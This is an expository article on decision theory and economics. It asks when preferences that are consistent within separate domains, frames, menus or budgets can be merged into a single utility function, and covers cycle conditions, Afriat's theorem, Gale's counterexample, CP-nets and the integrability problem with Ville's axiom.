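# Can locally coherent preferences be combined into one consistent utility function?

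## What does it mean for preferences to fit together?

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a comparison in which a person either ranks one option above another or regards the two as equally good. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. Much of economic theory describes a person by one such function, covering everything the person might choose. But anyone can observe only a small part of this, such as some choices about jobs, some choices about insurance, or the answers to a questionnaire with one particular wording. The preferences in each of these collections can be consistent with one another and still conflict with those in the other collections. Combining the collections means finding a single ranking or utility function that reproduces them all. Sometimes none exists, and anyone who has to act on the person's preferences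 then needs another way to proceed.

### Preferences and utility functions

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) treat a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person ticks one of three boxes: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. "x is at least as good as y" means that the person ticked the first box or the third. The answers form a preference relation if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person has an answer for every pair. Transitivity means that whenever x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. Neither condition restricts what the person likes, so someone who ranks holidays by the number of letters in the destination's name satisfies both.

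The questionnaire in Rubinstein's *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* (2012) leaves out some answers that people would like to give, including "I have no opinion", "it depends on the circumstances", and anything about intensity, such as loving x and hating y. Rubinstein also requires the same answer whichever option comes first in the question. These exclusions matter a lot for combining preferences, because an honest person whose local preferences are each orderly but clash with one another would want to tick "it depends on the circumstances".

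A function u represents a preference relation if x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). When the number of options is finite, every complete and transitive relation has such a function. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by assigning 1 to the worst option, or to all the worst options if several tie, then 2 to the worst of what remains, and so on until every option has a number. In their example, a visitor to a cinema with 2,000 seats wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, far to the left. The procedure numbers the seats from 1 to 2,000. Conversely, any relation represented by a utility function is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. With finitely many options, finding a utility function is therefore the same task as finding a ranking.

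This link can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are the points of a square, each with two coordinates between 0 and 1, and the person gives the first coordinate absolute priority and uses the second only to break ties. This "lexicographic" preference is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. For each value a of the first coordinate, the person prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so there would have to be a gap between their utilities. The gaps for different values of a could not overlap. Every gap would contain a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1, and Cantor proved that there are too few fractions for that.

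Debreu's theorem excludes such cases. On the spaces economists normally use, such as bundles of goods, every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function. A preference relation is continuous if a weak preference that holds for every pair in a converging sequence also holds in the limit. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the result to both Herman Wold in 1943 and Gérard Debreu in 1954.

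The numbers in these results represent only the order of the options. If u represents a ranking, so does any increasing transformation of it, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 represent the same ranking. Economists call this ordinal utility. Comparing the step from the worst option to the middle one with the step from the middle one to the best requires cardinal utility, whose differences are comparable. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual analogy. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, but 43° exceeds 41° by as much as 29° exceeds 27°.

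The standard way to derive cardinal utilities is from choices between lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, if the preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous and if mixing the same third lottery into two others never reverses the preference between them. The utility function is then unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The proof outlined on the HET Website first builds a utility function for lotteries from the preferences, then shows that it has the form of an average over outcomes. To measure the utility of a middle prize, we can set the utility of the best prize to 1 and the worst to 0. If the person is indifferent between the middle prize for certain and a 70 percent chance of the best prize (with the worst one otherwise),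 the middle prize has utility 0.7.

### Domains, frames and menus

Preferences can be local to a domain, a frame or a menu. A domain is a set of options that a person compares with one another, such as jobs or insurance policies. A frame is a way of describing options or asking a question that leaves the options themselves unchanged. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Preferences are locally coherent if they don't contradict one another within one domain, one frame or one type of menu. A global representation is a single ranking or utility function that reproduces all of these local preferences.

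For domains, local coherence means that preferences are complete and transitive within each domain. There may be no comparisons between domains. Someone who has ranked jobs and ranked insurance policies may never have compared a job with a policy, in which case their preferences as a whole are incomplete. A global representation adds the missing comparisons without changing the existing ones. Even when this is possible, the person may not have the added comparisons in mind or accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could be closed in several ways, and those that cannot be closed. Its example of the third kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

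Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model a choice situation as a set of options A and a frame f. The frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or the option that an online shop has preselected. Osborne and Rubinstein found a framing effect in a questionnaire about holidays. Two of the packages described the same weekend in Paris but listed the hotel, food and price in a different order. Almost everyone called the two equally good, but a quarter of the participants gave answers that violated transitivity when they compared the two with a third package.

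Local coherence under frames means that each frame has its own ordering of the options and the person picks the top available option in that ordering. The simplest global representation is a single ordering that holds in every frame. Salant and Rubinstein also examine a weaker form, in which an observer cannot see the frames and records only which options the person picks from each set under at least one frame. They give conditions under which one complete and transitive ranking accounts for that record. Such a ranking can contain almost no information, though. If a voter always picks the first name on the ballot, each candidate will be picked under some order of names, so a ranking in which all candidates tie fits the record but doesn't show that the voter goes by ballot order.

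When we call a feature of a situation a frame, we are judging that it should make no difference. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a matchmaker who ranks the same men differently for different women is not showing a framing effect, because the woman is part of the outcome.

From one menu to another, the options and their descriptions stay fixed and only the set on offer changes. Choices from all menus maximize one utility function exactly when they satisfy two axioms, and lecture slides from Columbia University give the proof. Under the first, usually called α, an option that is choosable from a menu stays choosable when other options are removed. Under the second, β, if two options are both choosable from a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still choosable or neither is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that violates α. Erna, a dinner guest,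 can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices from two-option menus may be consistent with one another, and so may her choices from larger menus, but no single ranking of "apple", "orange" and "nothing" produces both. One could reply that taking the last apple and taking one of several pieces of fruit are different options, which would remove the violation.

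### Work, exercise and insurance

Suppose a person makes three kinds of choices. In choices about work, they value an hour of free time at $20. In choices about exercise, they give up an hour of free time for one more healthy day. In choices about insurance, they value a healthy day at $30. They always prefer more of each good to less, and the rates stay constant over the small amounts involved.

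| Domain | Even trade | A utility function that fits the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 hour for $20 | dollars + 20 × hours |
| Exercise | 1 hour for 1 healthy day | hours + healthy days |
| Insurance | 1 healthy day for $30 | dollars + 30 × healthy days |

Each row is consistent on its own, but the rows conflict when combined. A healthy day is worth an hour in the exercise choices, and an hour is worth $20 in the work choices, so a healthy day should be worth $20. In the insurance choices it is worth $30. A utility function for all three domains would have to give the same number to $20, an hour, a healthy day and $30. That would make $20 and $30 equally good, which contradicts the preference for more money.

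The clash also shows up as a cycle of choices that starts and ends at $25. At work, the person prefers $25 to an hour of free time. In choices about exercise, they value the hour exactly as much as a healthy day. In choices about insurance, they prefer the healthy day to $25.

A single utility function can fit the preferences in any two of the three domains, but not in all three. Work and exercise fit the function dollars + 20 × hours + 20 × healthy days, work and insurance fit dollars + 20 × hours + 30 × healthy days, and exercise and insurance fit dollars + 30 × hours + 30 × healthy days.

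The conflict depends on the hour, the dollar and the healthy day being the same goods in every domain, as the example stipulates. With real people that is often doubtful. Someone who dislikes running gives up the hour and also has to endure the run. If avoiding the run is worth $10 to that person, the true price of a healthy day is $30 and the conflict disappears.

### Three ways a combination can fail

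The simplest failure is a contradiction between preferences over the same options. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2025) studies rankings from many sources that each cover only some of the options, such as conference reviewers who each read a different share of the submissions. If two sources rank the same pair in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both. The same would happen to the person above if the employer started a wellness scheme that offered $25 or a healthy day, and the person took the money. Their preferences at work and in insurance would then rank that pair in opposite orders.

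A cycle through several domains is harder to spot. Sargsyan constructs a case with three sources: one ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and the last ranks C above A. Any two of them have just one option in common, so there is no pair for them to disagree about, and a check of the sources two at a time finds no conflict. Still, no ranking of A, B and C respects all three. The work–exercise–insurance example has the same shape, with $25 as A, the hour as B and the healthy day as C, except that the middle link is an indifference and not a strict preference. (For purchases at varying prices and budgets, Afriat's theorem connects the absence of such cycles to the existence of a utility function.)

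Finally, two domains can rank every outcome in the same order but have scales that do not match. Suppose a person's choices about work and about insurance both include gambles over $0, $50 and $100, and the person prefers more money in both. At work, the person gives up a sure $50 for a gamble between $100 and $0 when the chance of winning exceeds 50 percent, but in insurance only when it exceeds 70 percent. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, then $50 has utility 0.5 on the work scale and 0.7 on the insurance scale. Changing the zero or unit of either scale cannot remove the mismatch, because the utility of $50 stays at the same fraction of the distance between the utilities of $0 and $100. If the gambles themselves count as options, this is also a contradiction on shared options. A separate name is still useful because the conflict does not appear in the rankings of the sure amounts.

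Scales can also fail to match for lack of information. If two domains have no outcome in common and the person never compares outcomes across them, nothing determines how many units on one scale equal a unit on the other. Many joint utility functions then fit the person's choices equally well.

### Whether one function fits and whether it should

Whether a single function reproduces someone's preferences is a factual question that depends on what the person chooses or reports, and on whether the function has to preserve only order or differences as well. No single function reproduces the preferences of the person with the three exchange rates. That doesn't settle the normative question of whether the preferences ought to fit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that examples of cyclic preferences can show that actual people have them, but a defender of transitivity may attribute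 the cycles to ignorance or irrationality and keep the requirement for ideally rational agents. Rubinstein is happy to study rational agents while granting that almost nobody deliberates like one. He compares the idea of rationality to the idea of being good, which would keep its meaning in a society where everyone was evil.

A person whose choices all fit one utility function may also be choosing badly, and Salant and Rubinstein warn that inferring well-being from choices requires a strong assumption of its own. The best-known argument for consistency is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave the agent worse off. Even if that argument succeeds, it does not determine what the person in the example should change. The person could restore consistency by valuing the hour at $30, by paying only $20 for a healthy day, or by giving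 up an hour and a half of free time to gain one.

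## When can separate rankings be merged into one?

The three exchange rates in the work–exercise–insurance example conflict because they produce a cycle. When there are finitely many options and only their order matters, rankings can be merged unless they produce a cycle. To test a set of rankings, we pool their comparisons and look for a chain of preferences that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. If there is no such chain, a single ranking reproduces the ranking in every domain, and a utility function can represent it.

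### Why cycles are the only obstacle

We can list every weak preference that some domain contains, in the form "x is at least as good as y", and mark the strict ones. Without the marks, if one domain ranked x above y and another ranked y above x, the list would contain a weak preference in each direction, and the contradiction would look like indifference.

Suppose a utility function u reproduces the ranking in every domain. Then u never rises along a chain of weak preferences, and it falls at each strict one. A chain that started and ended at x and included a strict preference would require u(x) > u(x), so no such chain exists.

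Conversely, suppose that no cycle contains a strict preference. Whenever one chain leads from x to y and another leads back, the two options must tie, so we put them in the same group. Chains between different groups run only one way. Since there are finitely many groups, some group has nothing above it. Otherwise we could keep moving to a higher group and would eventually return to one we had left. We rank that top group first, remove it and repeat with the rest. The resulting ranking keeps every strict preference. If x is strictly preferred to y, no chain leads from y back to x, so they are in different groups and x's group is ranked higher.

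Indifferences count as links in these cycles. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a and b, indifferent between b and c, and strictly prefers c to a. No utility function fits these preferences, even though they contain no cycle made only of strict preferences. A person who reports a tie whenever a difference is too small to notice could easily give these answers, with each tie in a different domain. A cycle that depends on ties is therefore weaker evidence of a real conflict than a cycle of strict preferences.

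One of two classical theorems on this question is Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 result that every partial order extends to a total order. A partial order is transitive and has no ties, but it may leave some pairs uncompared. The proof takes an uncompared pair a and b, puts a above b, and adds every comparison that follows by transitivity. This cannot create a cycle, because b was not already above a. With finitely many options, repeating this step ranks every pair. With infinitely many, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice.

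Szpilrajn's theorem assumes transitivity, which pooled comparisons usually lack. If one domain is {a, b} and another is {b, c}, nobody has compared a with c. In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura proved without this assumption that a relation extends to a complete and transitive ranking, with all its strict preferences intact, exactly when no cycle contains a strict preference. Gorno and Monteiro show that this condition also guarantees a suitable utility function when the options are countably infinite. It is not enough for larger sets, as the lexicographic preference on the square shows.

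Checking whether rankings without ties can be merged is fast. Sargsyan draws an arrow from each option to the next one down in every source's ranking, then searches for a closed loop of arrows. If there is no loop, any order that follows the arrows is a merged ranking. With 12 options and five sources, this check took about a millisecond, while trying all 479 million possible orders would have taken an estimated 2.7 minutes. Counting the merged rankings would show how much the data leave open, but it is much harder. It belongs to a class of counting problems (#P-complete) for which nobody knows a fast method.

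### Adding domains one at a time

Two complete and transitive rankings that agree on their shared options can always be merged into one. To prove this, suppose the pooled comparisons from domains X and Y contained a cycle with a strict preference. The steps can't all come from one domain, because a transitive ranking has no such cycle. Wherever several steps in a row come from the same domain, transitivity lets us replace them with one step, which is strict if any of them was. The steps now alternate between X and Y, so every option left in the cycle belongs to both domains. Since the two rankings agree on those options, X's ranking would contain the whole cycle, which is impossible.

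The merged ranking may not be unique. Suppose one domain ranks p, s, q, t from best to worst and the other ranks s, r, t. Every merged ranking puts p first, s second and t last, but q and r can go in either order or tie.

We can extend the result to many domains by adding them one at a time, provided that the options each new domain shares with the earlier ones all lie in a single earlier domain. Suppose we have merged the rankings of the earlier domains into one ranking M, and all the options that a new domain D shares with them lie in the earlier domain E. M orders the options in E exactly as E's own ranking does. So if the rankings of D and E agree on the options they share, D's ranking also agrees with M, and we can merge the two by the two-domain result. We therefore only need to check that the rankings of each pair of domains agree on their shared options.

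Database theorists call this the running intersection property. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) lists examples. A path such as {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} has the property. The ring {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, a} does not, because the third domain shares c and a with the earlier domains, but neither of those contains both.

Sargsyan's cycle of three sources has the same shape as this ring, which is the smallest case in which merging can fail even though no two domains disagree. Merging can also succeed in a ring, because only two of the eight possible combinations of three strict preferences form a cycle. In a ring of n two-option domains, two of the 2ⁿ combinations form a cycle.

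Rings also make the order of merging matter. Suppose the person prefers a to b in one domain and c to b in another. Someone who merges these two domains first might put a above c. If the third domain ranks c above a, it conflicts with the merged ranking, even though the order c, a, b fits all three domains. This conflict cannot happen under the running intersection property, because an earlier domain has already fixed the order of all the options that the new domain shares with those already merged.

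One way to deal with a ring is to ask the person to rank the options its domains share. Atserias and Kolaitis give the example of {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {e, f, a}, which form a ring through a, c and e. Adding the domain {a, c, e} gives the collection the running intersection property. If the original rankings conflict around the ring, the new ranking of a, c and e must contradict at least one of them, so comparing two domains reveals the conflict.

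For database tables the property is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever a collection of column sets lacks it, some tables with those columns agree two at a time but do not come from any single larger table. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) traces this result to a 1983 paper by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, and a counterpart for probability distributions to Vorob'ev in 1962. Rankings can sometimes be merged without the property. The domains {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} lack it, but rankings of them that agree two at a time always merge. Every three options appear together in one of the domains, so the pooled comparisons cover every pair and are transitive on every three. Transitivity only involves three options at a time, so the pooled comparisons form a ranking.

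### Choices from budgets

A purchase contains less information than a ranking, because it puts one bundle above everything else the person could have afforded but leaves the rest unordered. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), explains how to look for cycles in such data. Each observation is a list of prices and the bundle the person bought at those prices. We also have to assume that the person prefers more to less, because any set of purchases is consistent with being indifferent between all bundles.

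A bundle x is revealed preferred to y if y cost no more than x when the person bought x. It is strictly revealed preferred if y cost less, since the money left over would have bought y and a little extra. Three axioms rule out different cycles:

- The weak axiom (WARP) rules out two purchases in which x is revealed preferred to y and y is strictly revealed preferred to x.
- The strong axiom (SARP) rules out every cycle of different bundles, of any length, even if none of the preferences in it is strict.
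- The generalized axiom (GARP) rules out cycles of any length that contain a strict revealed preference.

Someone who buys an apple one day and a pear the next, when both cost the same, violates SARP but not GARP. GARP allows indifference, while SARP requires a single best bundle in every budget.

A person violates GARP if they buy two units of the first good and one of the second, written (2, 1), when the prices are also (2, 1), but buy (1, 2) when the prices are (1, 2). Both times, they buy more of the more expensive good. Each purchase makes sense alone. But each bundle cost 5 when the person bought it, and the other would have cost 4, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

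Consistent preferences can sometimes produce such a pattern when goods are indivisible. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units, and who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). These choices violate GARP, but they fit someone who cares only about the total number of units, because no affordable bundle had more than one. Indivisibility doesn't explain the case above. At prices (2, 1) the person could have bought (1, 3) for 5, which is better than (1, 2), so choosing (2, 1) still implies a preference for it over (1, 2). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies the opposite preference.

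### Afriat's theorem

GARP is clearly necessary for utility maximization when more is better, since utility cannot fall along a cycle and end where it began. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that it is also sufficient. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p, and number the purchases so that the person bought xₜ at prices pₜ. For finitely many purchases, three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
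2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the person could afford.

We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle xₜ and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money when xₜ was bought. Under the inequality, the utility of any other bundle xₛ can exceed uₜ by at most λₜ times the extra amount that xₛ would have cost.

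These numbers define a utility function U, where U(x) is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all purchases t. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) equals uₜ. If the person could have afforded y when buying xₜ, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uₜ and y is no better than xₜ.

The harder step is to derive the numbers from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the purchases into levels. They place each purchase below any other that is revealed preferred to it, unless the two are revealed preferred to each other. They assign u = 0 and λ = 1 to purchases on the top level, then work downwards. For each purchase, they choose u low enough to satisfy the inequalities for higher purchases and λ high enough to satisfy the purchase's own inequalities. Raising λ works because the higher bundles were too expensive when the person made the lower purchase. The construction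 uses GARP only to ensure that no purchase is strictly revealed preferred to another on its own level.

In the example above, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive. If the person had instead bought (1, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 1) at prices (1, 2), each purchase would have cost 4, and the other bundle would have cost 5 at the same prices. Neither bundle is then revealed preferred to the other, so we can set u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases. If a and b are the amounts of the two goods, the utility function is the smaller of 2a + b − 4 and a + 2b − 4.

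Afriat later proposed a measure of how badly a set of purchases violates GARP. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the person spent, and counts a bundle as revealed worse only if it would have fitted the smaller budget. The efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, each shrunken budget is 5e and the other bundle costs 4. For any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain. At 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly as much as the shrunken budget, so the cycle contains only weak preferences and GARP holds. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists often interpret as a waste of up to 20 percent of the budget. Experimenters use the index to score people's consistency.

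The same approach works for options other than bundles of goods. Dziewulski and colleagues report a 2017 theorem by Nishimura, Ok and Quah that covers any set of options with some order of dominance, such as "more money sooner" or "a better chance of every prize". Its proof applies Szpilrajn's theorem to the revealed preferences and the dominance relation together. Adding a dominance relation can make even a single choice inconsistent. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed, and a claim that pays a dollar on heads costs two tokens while one that pays a dollar on tails costs one. A person who buys one heads claim cannot violate GARP with that purchase alone, but the choice conflicts with dominance, because two tails claims would have cost the same and given an equal chance of twice the money.

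### Gale's example and the third good

With only two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Rose with proving in 1958 that WARP and GARP are then equivalent. With three goods they are not. In 1960 the mathematician David Gale constructed a demand function, a rule that gives the bundle bought at every set of prices and every budget, that satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strong one. Three purchases are enough to show the pattern:

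| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | A = (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 1) | B = (0, 2, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 2, 2) | C = (1, 0, 2) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The person could have afforded B but not C when they bought A, C but not A when they bought B, and A but not B when they bought C. No two purchases contradict each other, so the weak axiom holds. But A is strictly revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, as in the ring of three domains. The efficiency index is again 0.8.

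*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) uses a function of two bundles, r(x, y), to represent purchases that pass only the weak axiom. The function is positive when x is better than y and changes sign when the bundles are swapped. An ordinary utility function is the special case r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Without that restriction, r can be positive at every step of a cycle. The number of goods also matters for smooth rates of exchange. In *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, Hosoya (2024) proves that a similar no-cycle condition holds automatically for two goods but is very demanding for three or more.

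### Conditional preferences

People often state preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "if we go to the sea, I would rather go in summer". Computer scientists write such rules as a conditional preference network, or CP-net, which Craig Boutilier and four co-authors set out in full in 2004. A CP-net has a node for each attribute of an outcome, here the place and the season. An arrow from one attribute to another means that the preference over the second depends on the value of the first. Each rule compares two outcomes that differ in only one attribute. A CP-net is consistent if some ranking of all the outcomes satisfies every rule, which again means that the comparisons contain no cycle.

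Suppose a person prefers the sea to the mountains in either season. They also prefer summer to winter when at the sea, but winter to summer when in the mountains. These preferences give a complete ranking, from best to worst: sea in summer, sea in winter, mountains in winter, mountains in summer.

Rules like these are always consistent if the arrows between attributes form no cycle. In that case, we can list the attributes so that each one comes after those it depends on. To compare two outcomes, we find the first attribute on the list in which they differ and apply its rule. The rule gives a definite answer because the outcomes match on all the earlier attributes. The resulting ranking of all the outcomes obeys every rule, because the outcomes that a rule compares differ only in that rule's own attribute.

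If the attributes depend on each other, the rules can produce a cycle. Suppose a person prefers the sea in summer and the mountains in winter, but prefers winter when at the sea and summer when in the mountains. The sea in summer then ranks above the mountains in summer, followed by the mountains in winter and the sea in winter, which in turn ranks above the sea in summer. Mutual dependence doesn't always create a cycle. If the person instead prefers summer at the sea and winter in the mountains, the rules are consistent and leave only two comparisons open: the sea in summer against the mountains in winter, and the sea in winter against the mountains in summer.

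Judy Goldsmith and colleagues proved in 2008 that checking whether a CP-net with mutual dependence is consistent is, in general, PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The fast search for loops described earlier does not help much, because its running time grows with the number of outcomes. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion outcomes, and a cycle among them can be far longer than the list of rules that produces it.

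## When do local rates of exchange come from a utility function?

When goods come in continuous amounts, rates of exchange also describe a person's preferences. The rate between two goods is the amount of one that the person would just be willing to give up per unit of the other, and it holds only for small trades from a given bundle. The integrability problem is to determine when a single utility function accounts for all of these rates, meaning that the rates at every bundle equal the ratios of the function's marginal utilities. A good's marginal utility is the extra utility per unit from having slightly more of it.

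We can record the rates by giving each good a value at each bundle. If goods 1 and 2 have values 2 and 1 at some bundle, the person would give up two units of good 2 per unit of good 1 gained. Only the ratios matter, so values of 4 and 2 would represent the same rate. We write gᵢ(x) for the value of good i at bundle x. These values form a vector field, and a utility function u fits it if ∂u/∂xᵢ = λ(x)gᵢ(x) for every good i, where λ(x) is a positive number that may vary with x.

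The work–exercise–insurance example does not define a vector field, because its three rates conflict at a single bundle. When each good has one value at each bundle, the rates there always agree, so any remaining conflict must come from how the rates change between bundles.

### The condition on three goods

If there are only two goods, both always with positive value, a utility function exists if the rates vary smoothly. Each bundle is a point on a plane, and the rate there gives the slope of an indifference curve, −g₁/g₂. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, writes this as a differential equation whose solutions are the indifference curves. One curve passes through each point. Numbering the curves so that those farther out get higher numbers gives a utility function.

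With three goods, the rates at a bundle determine a small flat patch of trades that leave the person indifferent. A utility function exists only if these patches join up into surfaces.

To see what this requires, suppose that u exists and is smooth. Its marginal utilities are λg₁, λg₂ and λg₃. For any smooth function, the marginal utility of good 2 changes with the amount of good 3 exactly as fast as the marginal utility of good 3 changes with the amount of good 2. The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiply the equation for each pair by the value of the remaining good and add the three equations. Every term with a derivative of λ cancels, which leaves

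g₁(∂g₂/∂x₃ − ∂g₃/∂x₂) + g₂(∂g₃/∂x₁ − ∂g₁/∂x₃) + g₃(∂g₁/∂x₂ − ∂g₂/∂x₁) = 0.

Hosoya calls this condition (B). With more than three goods, it has to hold for every triple. With two goods, every triple repeats a good, so the left side is always zero.

Two examples show the difference. In the first, the values at the bundle (x₁, x₂, x₃) are (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂). Both ∂g₂/∂x₃ and ∂g₃/∂x₂ equal x₁, so the first bracket is zero, and so are the others. These values are the marginal utilities of u = x₁x₂x₃.

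In the second example, the values are (x₂, x₃, x₁). ∂g₂/∂x₃ is 1 and ∂g₃/∂x₂ is 0, so the first bracket is 1. The other two brackets are also 1, so the left side equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃. This sum is positive whenever all three amounts are positive, so no utility function fits these rates, even in a small region around one bundle.

But an interviewer who asked for all three of the second field's rates at any one bundle would never find a contradiction. At (1, 2, 3), for example, the field's values are (2, 3, 1), so a unit of good 1 is worth two thirds of a unit of good 2, and two thirds of a unit of good 2 is worth two units of good 3. The direct rate between goods 1 and 3 is also two.

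### Why the curl need not be zero

The differences in the brackets are, up to sign, the components of the field's curl. If the curl is zero at every bundle, as in the first example, the values are the marginal utilities of some function. Zero curl is sufficient for a utility function to exist but not necessary, because the marginal utilities of an ordinal utility function only need to be proportional to the values.

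Suppose we express the first field's values in units of good 3, as we might if good 3 were money. Dividing by x₁x₂ gives (x₃/x₁, x₃/x₂, 1). The rates don't change, so x₁x₂x₃ still fits them. But the value of good 1 now rises with the amount of good 3, while the value of good 3 is always 1, so the curl is no longer zero. Condition (B) still holds, because the curl's components add up to zero when each is multiplied by the value of the corresponding good. Hosoya proves that, in general, multiplying all the values at x by a positive number c(x) multiplies the left side of the condition by c(x)². Whether the left side is zero therefore doesn't depend on the units.

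### From Antonelli to Samuelson

G. B. Antonelli formulated the problem and stated the condition in an 1886 monograph. Vilfredo Pareto took up the problem in a series of papers in 1892–93 and seemed to require zero curl even for two goods. George Stigler and John Chipman later regarded this as a mistake. Suda argues that Pareto was using a different condition for a different purpose. Pareto believed at the time that marginal utilities were measurable, and wanted to add them up to get total utility. The total is the same along every path from one bundle to another exactly when the curl is zero. In the fifth part of the series, where he first mentioned ordinal utility, Pareto correctly stated that two goods need no condition.

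Pareto's *Manuale di economia politica* (1906) assumed that a utility function always exists, whatever the number of goods. The mathematician Vito Volterra objected to this in a generally favourable review, *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906). Pareto accepted the objection and replied with a theory of open cycles, which connected the failure of integrability with the order of consumption. If the order affects a person's total pleasure, a path of consumption that returns to the same bundle need not return to the same total. According to *The Paretian Theory of Ophelimity in Closed and Open Cycles*, Pareto was less interested in the integrability conditions than in measuring marginal utilities from the rates, whether or not those conditions held. One could also reply, as with Erna's apple, that soup before cake and cake before soup are different options.

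In 1950 Paul Samuelson described how a person whose rates fail the condition can be "easily cheated". The person may be indifferent between bundles x and y, between y and z, and between z and a bundle that contains, say, 90 percent of everything in x. Three trades that the person regards as even then leave them with less of every good.

For example, suppose two people, one with each of the two fields above, start with one unit of every good. They trade in tiny steps, always at the rates that apply to their current bundle.

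| Stage | Bundle under (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂) | Bundle under (x₂, x₃, x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Give up good 3 until good 1 reaches 1.5 | (1.5, 1, 0.667) | (1.5, 1, 0.595) |
| Give up good 2 until good 3 is back at 1 | (1.5, 0.667, 1) | (1.5, 0.220, 1) |
| Give up good 1 for good 2 until good 1 is back at 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.363, 1) |

The person with the first field returns to the starting bundle, because every trade keeps x₁x₂x₃ at 1. The person with the second field loses 64 percent of good 2, though no trade looks unfavourable at the time. Adding a tiny bonus to each trade would make them all look strictly favourable and still leave the person with less. The same trades in reverse would take them from 0.363 units of good 2 to a full unit.

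### Ville's axiom

Jean Ville had already turned this idea into a general requirement in 1946. A small step counts as an improvement if the person would favour it at their current rates. The person satisfies Ville's axiom if no path made up entirely of improvements leads back to its starting point. As with cycles among finitely many options, a utility function that fits the rates rules out such a path, because utility can't rise all the way round it.

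Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, showed that for smooth rates the axiom is equivalent to Antonelli's condition. They preferred the axiom because it has a clear behavioural meaning. Hosoya extends the equivalence to rates with kinks, for which condition (B) only has to hold almost everywhere. Hosoya also shows that anyone who violates the axiom is open to a version of Samuelson's scheme with just three stages.

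Each stage stays within a plane through the origin (the bundle with nothing in it). The problem is two-dimensional on any such plane, so the person has well-behaved indifference curves there. Hosoya uses these curves to define a preference between any two bundles x and y. The method follows the indifference curve from x, within the plane that contains both bundles, until it reaches a multiple of y, and then checks whether that multiple is larger or smaller than y. These preferences are complete and are transitive within every plane. They are transitive overall exactly when Ville's axiom holds.

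These planes are like the domains in the ring from the previous section. Two different planes share at most a single ray of bundles in fixed proportions, and the preferences on both planes rank larger bundles on that ray above smaller ones. The preferences on any two planes therefore can't conflict directly, but those on three planes can form a cycle.

Someone whose rates of exchange fit a utility function may still not be a utility maximizer. Suppose there are two goods and the marginal value of each equals its amount, so that u = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 fits. A person with $2 who faces a price of $1 for each good will stop trading at (1, 1), because their rate of exchange there matches the prices. But this is the worst bundle on which they could spend the $2. Hosoya excludes such cases with a second requirement, the weak weak axiom. If moving in the direction from y to x is an improvement at x, it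 must also be an improvement at y. A person's stopping points are those of a utility maximizer exactly when both axioms hold.

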